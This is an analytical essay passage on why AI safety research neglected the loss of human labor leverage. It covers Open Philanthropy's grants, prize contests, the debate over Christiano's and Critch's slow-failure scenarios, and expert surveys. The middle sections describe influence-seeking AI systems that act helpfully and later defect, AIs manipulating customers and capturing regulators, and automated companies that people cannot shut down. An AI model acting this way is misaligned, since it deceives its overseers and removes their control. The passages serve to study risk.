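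The last row shows how much the value of a grant depends on what the funder counts as existing work. Economists had long studied automation and wages, so Karnofsky could call the subject less neglected. Far fewer people were asking whether states would keep serving citizens whose work they no longer needed. If only $2 million of the invented $100 million goes to this narrower question, a grant for it is worth as much as a grant for takeover research, even though the problem is five times harder to work on.

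The formula leaves out timing, which was Karnofsky's first reason for the ranking. A funder can postpone work on a slow danger without thinking it unlikely.

### What the grants paid for

Daniel Dewey (2017), the program officer for AI, described the early grants in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He divided the area into misalignment risks and strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI. One strategic risk was a "shift in the way resources and rights are distributed". This is close to the political outcome in the labor-leverage model, but Dewey classified it as misuse by a government or company that had gained a strong advantage in AI.

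Dewey was much more confident about how to spend money on misalignment than on strategic risks. Machine learning departments already employed people with the right skills, so a funder could support professors, students and workshops. The largest grants to academics went to Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal. For strategic risks, Dewey said "we're not really sure how to build this field", because no academic discipline seemed to have the necessary people. This supports two of the alternative explanations, low tractability and missing expertise, better than it supports a low estimate of the danger.

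Later grants followed a similar pattern. When Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI, Karnofsky planned to visit the company about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support*. The highlights in Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* included support for MIRI, the research organization Ought and a second class of AI fellows. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed CHAI, a third class of fellows, the Washington think tank CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), and work on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them.

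CSET belonged to a growing program on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI affects society. In late 2020, Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that the program moved carefully because staff often could not tell whether reaching a goal would make things better or worse, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

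Sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant will do good or harm, can make the grant look much less attractive. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing almost nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Suppose, to extend the example, that half of that 60 percent is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 10 units, and the cost of each rises to $100,000. Policies to protect labor leverage would raise the same doubt. A law that slowed automation might preserve workers' bargaining power, or it might let a less democratic state take the lead in AI.

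Open Philanthropy's AI giving grew unevenly between 2015 and 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* uses a regression to estimate that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year over that period. The regression has only seven data points and a p-value of 0.11, so the trend could be due to chance.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $4.3 million, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 57 percent of what these three grantmakers spent. Including AI companies' own safety teams, at an estimated $32 million a year, lowers its share to about 41 percent.

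The overview defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI. It excludes spending on "near-term" concerns, and its first example of these is effects on the labor market. This boundary is reasonable for counting grants to alignment researchers. It also shows that, by 2023, at least one careful observer of the field considered AI's effects on workers a separate and more immediate subject.

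### The questions in the two contests

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million to people who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead, who announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the fund might need to focus on "entirely different aspects of the problem". He also named two formidable new problems that advanced AI could cause: loss of control to AI systems, and concentration of power, in which those with an edge in AI gain massive influence and misuse it.

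The contest's main questions covered only the first. Beckstead listed three propositions with his own probabilities:

- If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential because it loses control of AGI (15 percent).
- AGI arrives by 2043 (20 percent).
- AGI arrives by 2100 (60 percent).

An entrant could win $500,000 by moving the 15 percent figure down to 7 or up to 35, and $1.5 million by moving it below 3 or above 75. An argument about concentrated power could not win either of these prizes. The fund also promised at least $50,000 each to the three analyses that most informed its overall view of these issues, so work on other subjects had some chance of winning money.

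The omission is more striking because the contest's definition of AGI described an economy with no need for human labor, yet the contest covered only one way such an economy could go wrong. Beckstead asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI managers and AI workers would run entire companies.

One commenter warned at the time that the strongest arguments might be outside the competition's scope, including claims that another risk was more pressing or that nobody could do much about AI risk. Another offered to compete only if they could estimate the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power, and asked what the fund believed about the economic and political power of labor. FTX went bankrupt in November, and Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that the fund would probably never pay the prizes.

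Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, offering $225,000 in six prizes for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. Neither question covered concentrated power. The judges gave two-thirds of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous AGI systems might be, and the rest to clarifying the concepts.

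The narrow questions were practical. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from loss of control ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent, so a good essay could settle a tenfold disagreement within the organization that provided much of the field's funding. Judges also need questions whose answers they can compare. But writers learn from prizes which questions experts take seriously. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study of the field's origins, lists prize competitions among four ways the field's ideas develop and spread. These two contests came too late to explain why researchers neglected the leverage argument before 2022, but they may have prolonged the neglect.

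### Whether researchers followed the money

Karnofsky's history suggests that researchers also influenced the funder. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007 and doubted it for years, assuming that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, watched the reception of *Superintelligence* and heard reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. The effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had taken the problem seriously before he did.

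The technical advisers Karnofsky consulted most about when transformative AI might arrive were Amodei, Steinhardt and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah, all of whom he described as close friends. One reservation he listed in his case for funding was that he might be in an "echo chamber." Staff looked for skeptics, requesting 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well and holding 25. Those conversations could correct mistakes about machine learning, but they were less likely to reveal that a political scientist would have ranked the dangers differently.

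If Open Philanthropy took its view of AI risk largely from the field, its starting assumptions were not a separate cause of the neglect. In that case, it adopted the field's focus on AI takeover, and its grants then funded researchers and students who worked within that framing. It is hard to say how much difference the money made, because the people who accepted the grants mostly shared this view already.

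Open Philanthropy also spent more on economics than the 2016 ranking suggests. It gave $550,688 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research led by Neil Thompson, partly on how better algorithms affect economic growth. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists two larger four-year grants for the same program, $13,277,348 under *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* and $2,911,324 under *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)*. The three grants total about $16.7 million, equal to 5 percent of the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017.

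Some of Open Philanthropy's smaller grants came closer to addressing AI's effects on people. It gave the World Economic Forum up to $50,000 for a workshop on AI policy and future prosperity. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020) describes the resulting series, which brought together economists, AI specialists and science fiction authors. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* records a further $120,000 for a meeting on the economic and societal effects of transformative AI. One of the organizers was the Stanford lab led by Brynjolfsson, whose 2022 essay stated the core of the leverage argument, so the funder had some connection to him.

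These grants are evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy refused to fund economic research on AI, but weaker evidence that it wanted research on human leverage. The stated aims of the MIT grants were to model trends in AI and computing and their impacts, which would help a funder predict when transformative AI might arrive. Participants in a workshop on prosperity can easily assume that governments will want to share that prosperity.

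The governance grants are better counterevidence. Muehlhauser named GovAI, a research group then based at the Future of Humanity Institute, as a recipient of grants for work on how AI might develop and which policies would help. Ben Garfinkel, who worked there, published an essay on automation and the future of democracy in 2021. Open Philanthropy's support for his employer suggests that it was not trying to keep the subject out of the field. But general support for an institute leaves its staff free to choose their topics, so the grants are better evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated the leverage argument than that it deliberately funded it.

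Data on the wider field also show no consistent order between funding and research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, found that money for governance ran ahead of published research. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, scientific attention was about 37 times what would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Researchers could therefore build a large literature with little philanthropic money. But interpretability had help from AI companies, and companies that sell labor-saving software had less reason to pay for research on what happens when employers no longer need workers.

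The most direct evidence for the funder explanation would be proposals on the loss of human leverage that Open Philanthropy rejected. A list of grants does not include those, or the proposals that people never wrote because they had read the 2016 ranking.

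## Stories of slow failure by Christiano and Critch, 2019–2021

While Open Philanthropy was building up its grants for work on misaligned AI, the alignment researchers Christiano and Critch published accounts of catastrophe in which no single machine takes over. If the takeover-framing explanation is right, their colleagues should have either ignored these accounts or recast them as misalignment. Their colleagues responded to the accounts and argued, sometimes with good reason, that the failures were ordinary misalignment.

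### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described the two problems he considered most important if researchers fail at alignment. He thought that unless AI progress was very fast, failure would probably look different from the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In part one of the post, Christiano argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what institutions can measure and what people care about.

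One of Christiano's examples is crime statistics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 600 of them. A police system meant to cut reports by 180 could prevent 300 burglaries, 180 of which would have been reported, or it could persuade 180 victims that reporting is pointless. Both methods meet the goal, and the dishonest one may be cheaper.

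For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to reason about unaided, and they would need AI to correct the measures, but they would have to train that AI on something measurable too. Companies would make money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would only make them think they had succeeded. People would really get richer for some time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

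Part two of *What failure looks like* describes a more violent failure. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also perform well, because doing so gains it more influence. Good scores therefore do not show which kind of system the developers have built. Influence-seeking systems could spread through companies, police forces and armies while behaving helpfully. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some systems would fail, the failures would spread, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders would give an order and find that nobody carries it out. A reviewer described part two as Bostrom's treacherous turn happening piecemeal, in many systems across society.

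In both parts of Christiano's post, people lose influence because the AI systems have the wrong goals. If every system did exactly what its owner wanted, investors could use their money again and generals could command their armies, but a government that no longer needed its workers would still not need them. Christiano distinguishes between wealth on paper and effective control over resources. His investors keep only wealth on paper, whereas owners in the labor-leverage model keep real control. He does not discuss jobs, wages or taxes in the post.

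### Trade leverage in a technical agenda

A year later, Critch and Krueger (2020) used the word "leverage" in a research agenda for computer scientists, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They observed that most technical safety research dealt with one person giving tasks to one AI system. They doubted that this arrangement would last, because outsiders would want a share of any powerful system, its creators could make money by selling copies, and rivals would try to build their own. Several of the agenda's 29 research directions therefore concern many people, many systems or both.

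Critch and Krueger listed the "economic displacement of humans" among the dangerous social conditions. In their example, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions in finance and manufacturing, then expand into mining, oil and forestry. If a group of them could sustain an economy without people, humanity "would lose its trade leverage" over the corporations' actions. Critch and Krueger credited the mathematician Alan Turing with making a similar argument in 1951.

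This is very close to the labor-leverage argument, except that a machine economy, rather than a ruler or an owner, stops needing people. They also feared a different harm, that the machine economy would consume or pollute what humans need to survive. They wrote that an economy in which machines did most of the trading and consuming would be bleak but "not yet a global threat to human survival".

Critch and Krueger deliberately left out futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid a debate about what makes a future suboptimal. A state that permanently neglected its citizens but kept them alive would therefore fall outside their agenda. This omission was in a sense due to framing, but it came from their focus on extinction rather than from a picture of one AI seizing power. They called for ways to keep humans economically relevant, which would have helped with both extinction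 and permanent neglect.

### The production web, step by step

Critch developed this scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on 31 March 2021. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends toward the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

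His main example is the "production web", which he tells in several versions. The original goes like this:

1. Software firms sell "management assistants" that study a company's finances and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff without them.
2. Companies that rely heavily on the software negotiate and close deals faster. The rest fall behind, so there is strong pressure on every company to automate.
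3. Automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can eventually operate without any input from outside. Software and robots replace most of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks run by humans are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
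5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts cannot help much, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
6. People realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people.
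7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries must do the same or lose significance. All the versions end the same way because anyone who keeps humans in charge falls behind competitors. Persuading one company to keep its managers would not change the outcome.

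Critch saw two ways to intervene. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against marginalizing people, or societies could reduce the competitive pressure. He thought both were valuable and arguably necessary.

The companies stop needing workers in step 3 and stop needing to please anyone in step 6, so the story contains the core of the leverage argument. But no one in it loses a negotiation because they lack leverage. The workers retire comfortably. In the version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war. The governments have a motive to help but lack the power, as in Scott Alexander's essay on the ascended economy, which Critch cites as a predecessor.

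### Whether obedient AI would prevent the disaster

The main objection in the comments was that Critch had described misaligned AI without admitting it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that the management assistants were not pursuing their owners' goals. Christiano asked why a company would maximize production if the AI running it served the shareholders. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board, and that if oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories.

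Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, each company's board would at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. Because the meetings slowed the company down, the board would tell the AI to proceed without meetings, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Small errors would then accumulate. Critch compared this to raising 0.9999 to the power of a million, which gives almost zero. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment.

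They also disagreed about how much people would lose to competitors by spending money on human needs. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99 percent of income and one owner saves only 95 percent. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the owner keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 percent, of the original share. The loss is then closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Bostrom's hobbyists lose their share in the same way, but in Christiano's example the loss is so slow that it hardly matters.

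This calculation covers only people who own something. Christiano noted that, for everyone else, taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than competition would take away, and he asked what had happened to taxes in Critch's story. In the labor-leverage model, people can no longer insist on those taxes.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that AI advisers, if aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, would warn leaders that conflict or unregulated AI could kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He thought a bargain was feasible because few governments would need to agree, and they were rich enough to accept slower growth. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced at least $54 trillion of a world output of more than $130 trillion, and they had an even larger share of the AI industry.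 He added that these governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided nuclear war with one another.

Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. His argument also assumed that the great powers would have time to stop small firms and countries from catching up with them.

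Critch, who thought this kind of failure more likely than a takeover by one system, replied with a story about two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture begins to put business efficiency above everything else, so gradually that neither side's leaders see a reason to meet and stop it. The subculture makes its country more productive and then more threatening, so the rival lets a similar subculture grow. By the time the leaders understand the danger, they have little power to suppress the subcultures. The AI in this story is aligned with the subcultures' members.

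Critch's reply answers part of Shulman's argument, because an adviser's warning is useful only if it comes while leaders can still act. But Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also save and invest. Critch said that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them. Christiano pointed out that this assumes the subculture is already better at gaining influence, and the two did not reach agreement.

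Shulman's argument is strong against extinction but much weaker against the loss of labor leverage. In his argument, leaders act on an honest adviser's warning because they would die too. If automation left them richer and harder to remove, the adviser would have no such warning to give. Shulman also expected aligned AI to help officials identify and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow the government, but the same help could protect those officials from a popular revolt.

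Critch and Christiano came close to discussing this problem once, when Critch said that many people feel used by their employers, especially people with few other job options. Christiano called this an important complaint about an economic order that serves owners, managers and skilled workers better than others, but he did not see how it bore on Critch's claim that companies would fail their shareholders. He was right that it didn't bear on that claim, but they did not go on to discuss what happens to people who own no shares.

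### What researchers built on these stories

Critch returned to the production web in a paper with Stuart Russell, the head of CHAI. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classified large-scale AI harms by who is accountable for them, and used the story to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell argued that in the story's last stage, the automated companies have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being" because they supply one another. They compared such an industry to a colony that at first depends on its home country but later becomes independent enough to revolt. Their version of the story still included the companies' misaligned objectives and the threat of extinction.

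In 2024, Kasirzadeh illustrated her accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Mass unemployment strains society, along with manipulation, cyberattacks, AI-assisted bioterrorism and pervasive surveillance. In this scenario, unemployment is dangerous because it destabilizes the economy, whereas in the labor-leverage model the economy can be stable.

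| Account | Why people lose influence | If every AI obeyed its owner |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part one | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | The main cause disappears |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | AI systems seek influence for themselves | The main cause disappears |
| Critch and Krueger, economic displacement | Autonomous corporations no longer need to trade with people | Unclear, since the corporations may answer to no human |
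| Critch, production web | Competition removes people from decisions, and then companies stop needing them | Critch thought the danger would remain; Christiano and Shulman thought most of it would not |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | Several harms weaken institutions until a shock causes collapse | Much of the danger remains, because people can misuse obedient AI |
| Labor leverage | States and firms no longer need people's work, taxes or military service | The danger remains |

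The stories by Christiano and Critch were widely read within the field. Editors of the forum LessWrong selected both posts for special attention, and the posts later had scores of 437 and 271. Reading lists for new alignment researchers linked to them. One commenter said they made everyone they mentored study Critch's post, but another called it a distraction from the larger problem of AI systems that act as agents.

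Much of the later writing that drew on these accounts classified risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from earlier lists of AI dangers, includes Critch and Russell's taxonomy. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) cites both that taxonomy and Kasirzadeh. Interest in groups of AI systems also grew, partly because of Critch. By August 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published its *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), which has a section on failures that arise when agents interact. Research on these interactions can make AI agents safer without addressing whether a government still needs its citizens.

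This record rules out the strong version of the framing explanation. By 2021, prominent alignment researchers had published slow scenarios with many agents, and their colleagues had praised them and argued over the details. The record doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which researchers took slow failure seriously mainly as a form of misalignment. But the critics had some reason to put Critch's story in that category, since he had written that the companies' objectives were misaligned with human well-being, and he conceded in the comments that they were at least "imperfectly aligned".

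The funder explanation gets little support here. Critch and Russell both published on many-agent failure even though they worked at CHAI, which had received some of Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants.

The critics' judgments about which work was useful probably mattered more. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the production web required both misaligned AI and poor coordination, so largely fixing either would make it implausible. His best guess was that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment. Shulman doubted that technical research on interacting agents would help much, since well-aligned AI could do that research later. Critch argued that companies already had strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they wanted, so newcomers should instead study how companies and countries could bargain with one another. In *Andrew Critch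 on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the 2020 agenda, the host singled out the question of which safety problems industry would solve without outside help.

Christiano told Critch that he was skeptical of most of the specific research Critch recommended. Critch said this skepticism was a major reason he expected existential risk researchers to neglect many-agent problems for at least another three to five years. Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* almost four years later.

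## What AI risk researchers thought likely in 2020

In a survey from August 2020, researchers gave the slow loss of human influence about the same probability as takeover. This suggests that they didn't neglect it because they thought it less likely. The survey is a better guide to how common such beliefs were than arguments in a comment thread, which show only what a few prominent researchers believed.

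### The five scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 (56 percent) replied. The researchers worked independently or at organizations such as MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy.

Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

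- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future. This is part two of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- **Measurable goals:** AIs pursue substitutes for what people want, as in part one of the same post.
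- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
- **Misuse:** someone intentionally misuses AI, outside such a war.
- **Other.**

An answer of 10 percent means that one in ten AI-caused catastrophes would happen that way. It doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

The measurable-goals scenario is closest to gradual disempowerment. In the survey's wording, AIs pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", and as a result people "permanently lose some influence over the future". Respondents had to exclude cases in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred.

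The match is loose. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a much greater loss than "some influence". The cause also differs, since in their account people lose influence largely because AI replaces them, and the AI may appear to be aligned. None of the five scenarios was a good description of the view of a researcher who expected people to lose all their influence slowly, without any AI seeking it.

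### Similar odds and little confidence

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". The means were between 15 and 18 percent for the five scenarios and 25 percent for "other". On average, then, researchers considered the measurable-goals scenario about as likely as the single-agent takeover that Bostrom had made famous.

Individual researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two options 10 percent or less. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues noted that if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, their answers would have differed from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The actual figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option.

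Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). This counts against the lower-probability explanation, because people so unsure of their estimates can hardly have been sure that the slower danger was less likely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, adds the overall odds. The median respondent gave an AI-related catastrophe a chance of about 10 percent, though individual answers ran from 0.1 to 100 percent. Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of the absolute risk:

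0.10 × 0.10 to 0.125 ≈ 0.01

So a typical respondent might have given the single-agent takeover and the measurable-goals scenario a probability of around 1 percent each. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. But if 1 percent was too low to justify research on one scenario, it was too low for the other as well.

### Whether attention followed probability

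Clarke and colleagues pointed out that the superintelligence scenario had received "far more scrutiny than the others", even though respondents considered it no more likely. This result counts against the simplest version of the lower-probability explanation, in which researchers gave each danger attention in proportion to how likely it seemed. Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine the less familiar scenarios and look for new ones.

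That explanation could still hold if researchers' attention follows their probability estimates with a delay. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have chosen their research topics when takeover seemed much more likely, and researchers change topics more slowly than they change their minds. Clarke and colleagues also noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

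The delay could explain the state of research in 2020, but it explains the following years less well, because alignment researchers still did little work on the slower danger until 2025. The 69 percent figure is also ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues noted that respondents may have found Bostrom's argument as plausible as before, but lowered their estimates because other catastrophes now seemed more likely to happen first.

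Another defense is that alignment researchers could reasonably expect their work to reduce several risks at once. The superintelligence, influence-seeking and measurable-goals scenarios all involve AI with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50 percent. On this view, the field's focus on misalignment roughly matched its beliefs, even if its focus on a single superintelligent AI did not.

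This defense is strong for measurable goals, where better alignment would remove the main cause of the danger. It doesn't cover dangers that would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner. The median respondent assigned about half of the total probability to war, misuse and "other" rather than to the three misalignment scenarios.

Equally likely scenarios do not necessarily deserve equal effort. In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, calculated from the survey that improving cooperation would be about half as valuable as solving the hard version of alignment, if only the size of the problem counted. Clarke doubted that the results could support this comparison, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could make both war and misalignment less likely. Riche answered that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort more widely, and that weak evidence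 was still useful when nobody had anything more reliable.

Riche's point is reasonable, but the calculation also left out tractability and neglectedness, and the survey had no question about why respondents worked on what they did.

### The missing option

None of the five scenarios described people losing the leverage their labor gives them. The closest ones required misaligned AI or intentional misuse, but employers and governments could remove that leverage just by using obedient machines to cut costs.

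The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe was broad enough to include the loss of human leverage. It covered cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A researcher who feared a state that no longer needed its citizens could have put that fear under "other", the option with the highest median. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, but Clarke and colleagues published only abbreviated results, which left out those descriptions. They reported that most of these scenarios had no public write-up.

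Respondents might also have counted lost leverage as misuse. Astral Codex Ten's explanation of misuse included billionaires who use AI to get richer and become "a permanent feudal oligarchy". That is close to the outcome in the labor-leverage model, although the blog does not mention workers' bargaining power. Because respondents may have split the probability of lost leverage among several options, it cannot be estimated from the results.

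Clarke and colleagues wanted to look beyond the classic scenario, and they chose as options the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. Lost leverage was not among them, which suggests that it was not prominent among researchers by 2020. Its omission fits both the framing explanation and a simple lack of familiarity, but does not support the idea that researchers had considered lost leverage and rejected it.

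The label "Superintelligence" also fits the framing explanation. Clarke and colleagues said in a footnote that it was probably a mistake to name this scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many others. They had used the title because they thought this was the scenario most people remembered from the book. Evidently fewer people remembered Bostrom's chapter on an economy without human workers.

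The less familiar scenarios are also hard to compare with takeover because Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This removed some careless guesses, but it also meant that different groups of people could be rating different scenarios. Suppose 70 people rated takeover and only 40 rated measurable goals. If those 40 had studied the measurable goals scenario because they found it plausible, its average would be higher than if everyone had answered. The true gap between the two scenarios could then be wider than it looks.

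The survey offers only a weak test of the funder explanation. Open Philanthropy's staff were among the people invited, but the published results do not separate responses by employer. Astral Codex Ten reported that people tended to worry slightly more about their own subject, with policy researchers more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers more concerned about AI with the wrong goals. The difference seemed to be about 10 versus 15 percent. This tendency could mean that jobs shape beliefs or that people choose jobs that match their beliefs.

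### Later surveys of AI researchers and risk experts

Later surveys came closer to asking about lost leverage, but their questions differ too much for the percentages to form a trend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey from the fall of 2023, shows how much wording can matter. One group of researchers who had published at major AI venues estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen specifically because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent.

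The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so its higher figure must come from the wording or from differences between the two groups. The questions also combined extinction and disempowerment into a single outcome. An AI takeover and a slow loss of influence could both count, and it is impossible to tell from the answers which one a respondent had in mind.

In a separate set of questions, respondents to the same survey rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality. Two other scenarios matched the threat models more closely: near-full automation of labor leaving most people economically powerless, which is the economic half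 of the labor-leverage model, and a powerful AI with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe. More than 30 percent of respondents, but no more than 71 percent, thought each of these deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents could be concerned about a scenario because it was likely or because it would be disastrous, and their answers do not show which. Most of them were also not AI safety researchers, so their answers are poor evidence of what that smaller field believed.

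*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed AI safety experts, who are closer to the right population, when GPT-4 was a current model. Their most common account of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, though some instead emphasized extreme inequality, the collapse of human institutions and gradual human disempowerment. In 2020, experts had spread the probability almost equally across takeover and other scenarios. Takeover may have been more prominent in the interviews partly because people describing a disaster in their own words think of the familiar story first, but different experts also took part.

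Between September and November 2025, a broader group of experts gave separate estimates for power concentration and misalignment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon.

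If organizations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18 percent from "power centralization" and about 17 percent from misaligned AI. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 11 percent for power centralization and 9 percent for misalignment. Both gaps are too small to rank the two dangers with confidence. The 95 percent interval for the 18 percent estimate runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent.

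"Power centralization" meant AI-driven concentration of power and resources, especially among those who own powerful AI or have access to it. This definition is much closer to the labor-leverage model than anything in the 2020 survey, though it doesn't include a mechanism. Three other categories covered parts of the same idea: job losses and inequality, the economic devaluation of human effort, and the loss of human agency as people delegate decisions to AI. An expert worried about gradual disempowerment could have placed that concern in any of these categories.

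The threshold for catastrophe was also much lower than in 2020. Financial losses of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or a global collapse of democracy was enough. A short recession might meet the financial criterion without permanently changing anyone's influence. A gradual process could also be well under way by 2030 without having caused any catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that experts may find it easier to imagine severe harm from security threats than from gradual social and economic change.

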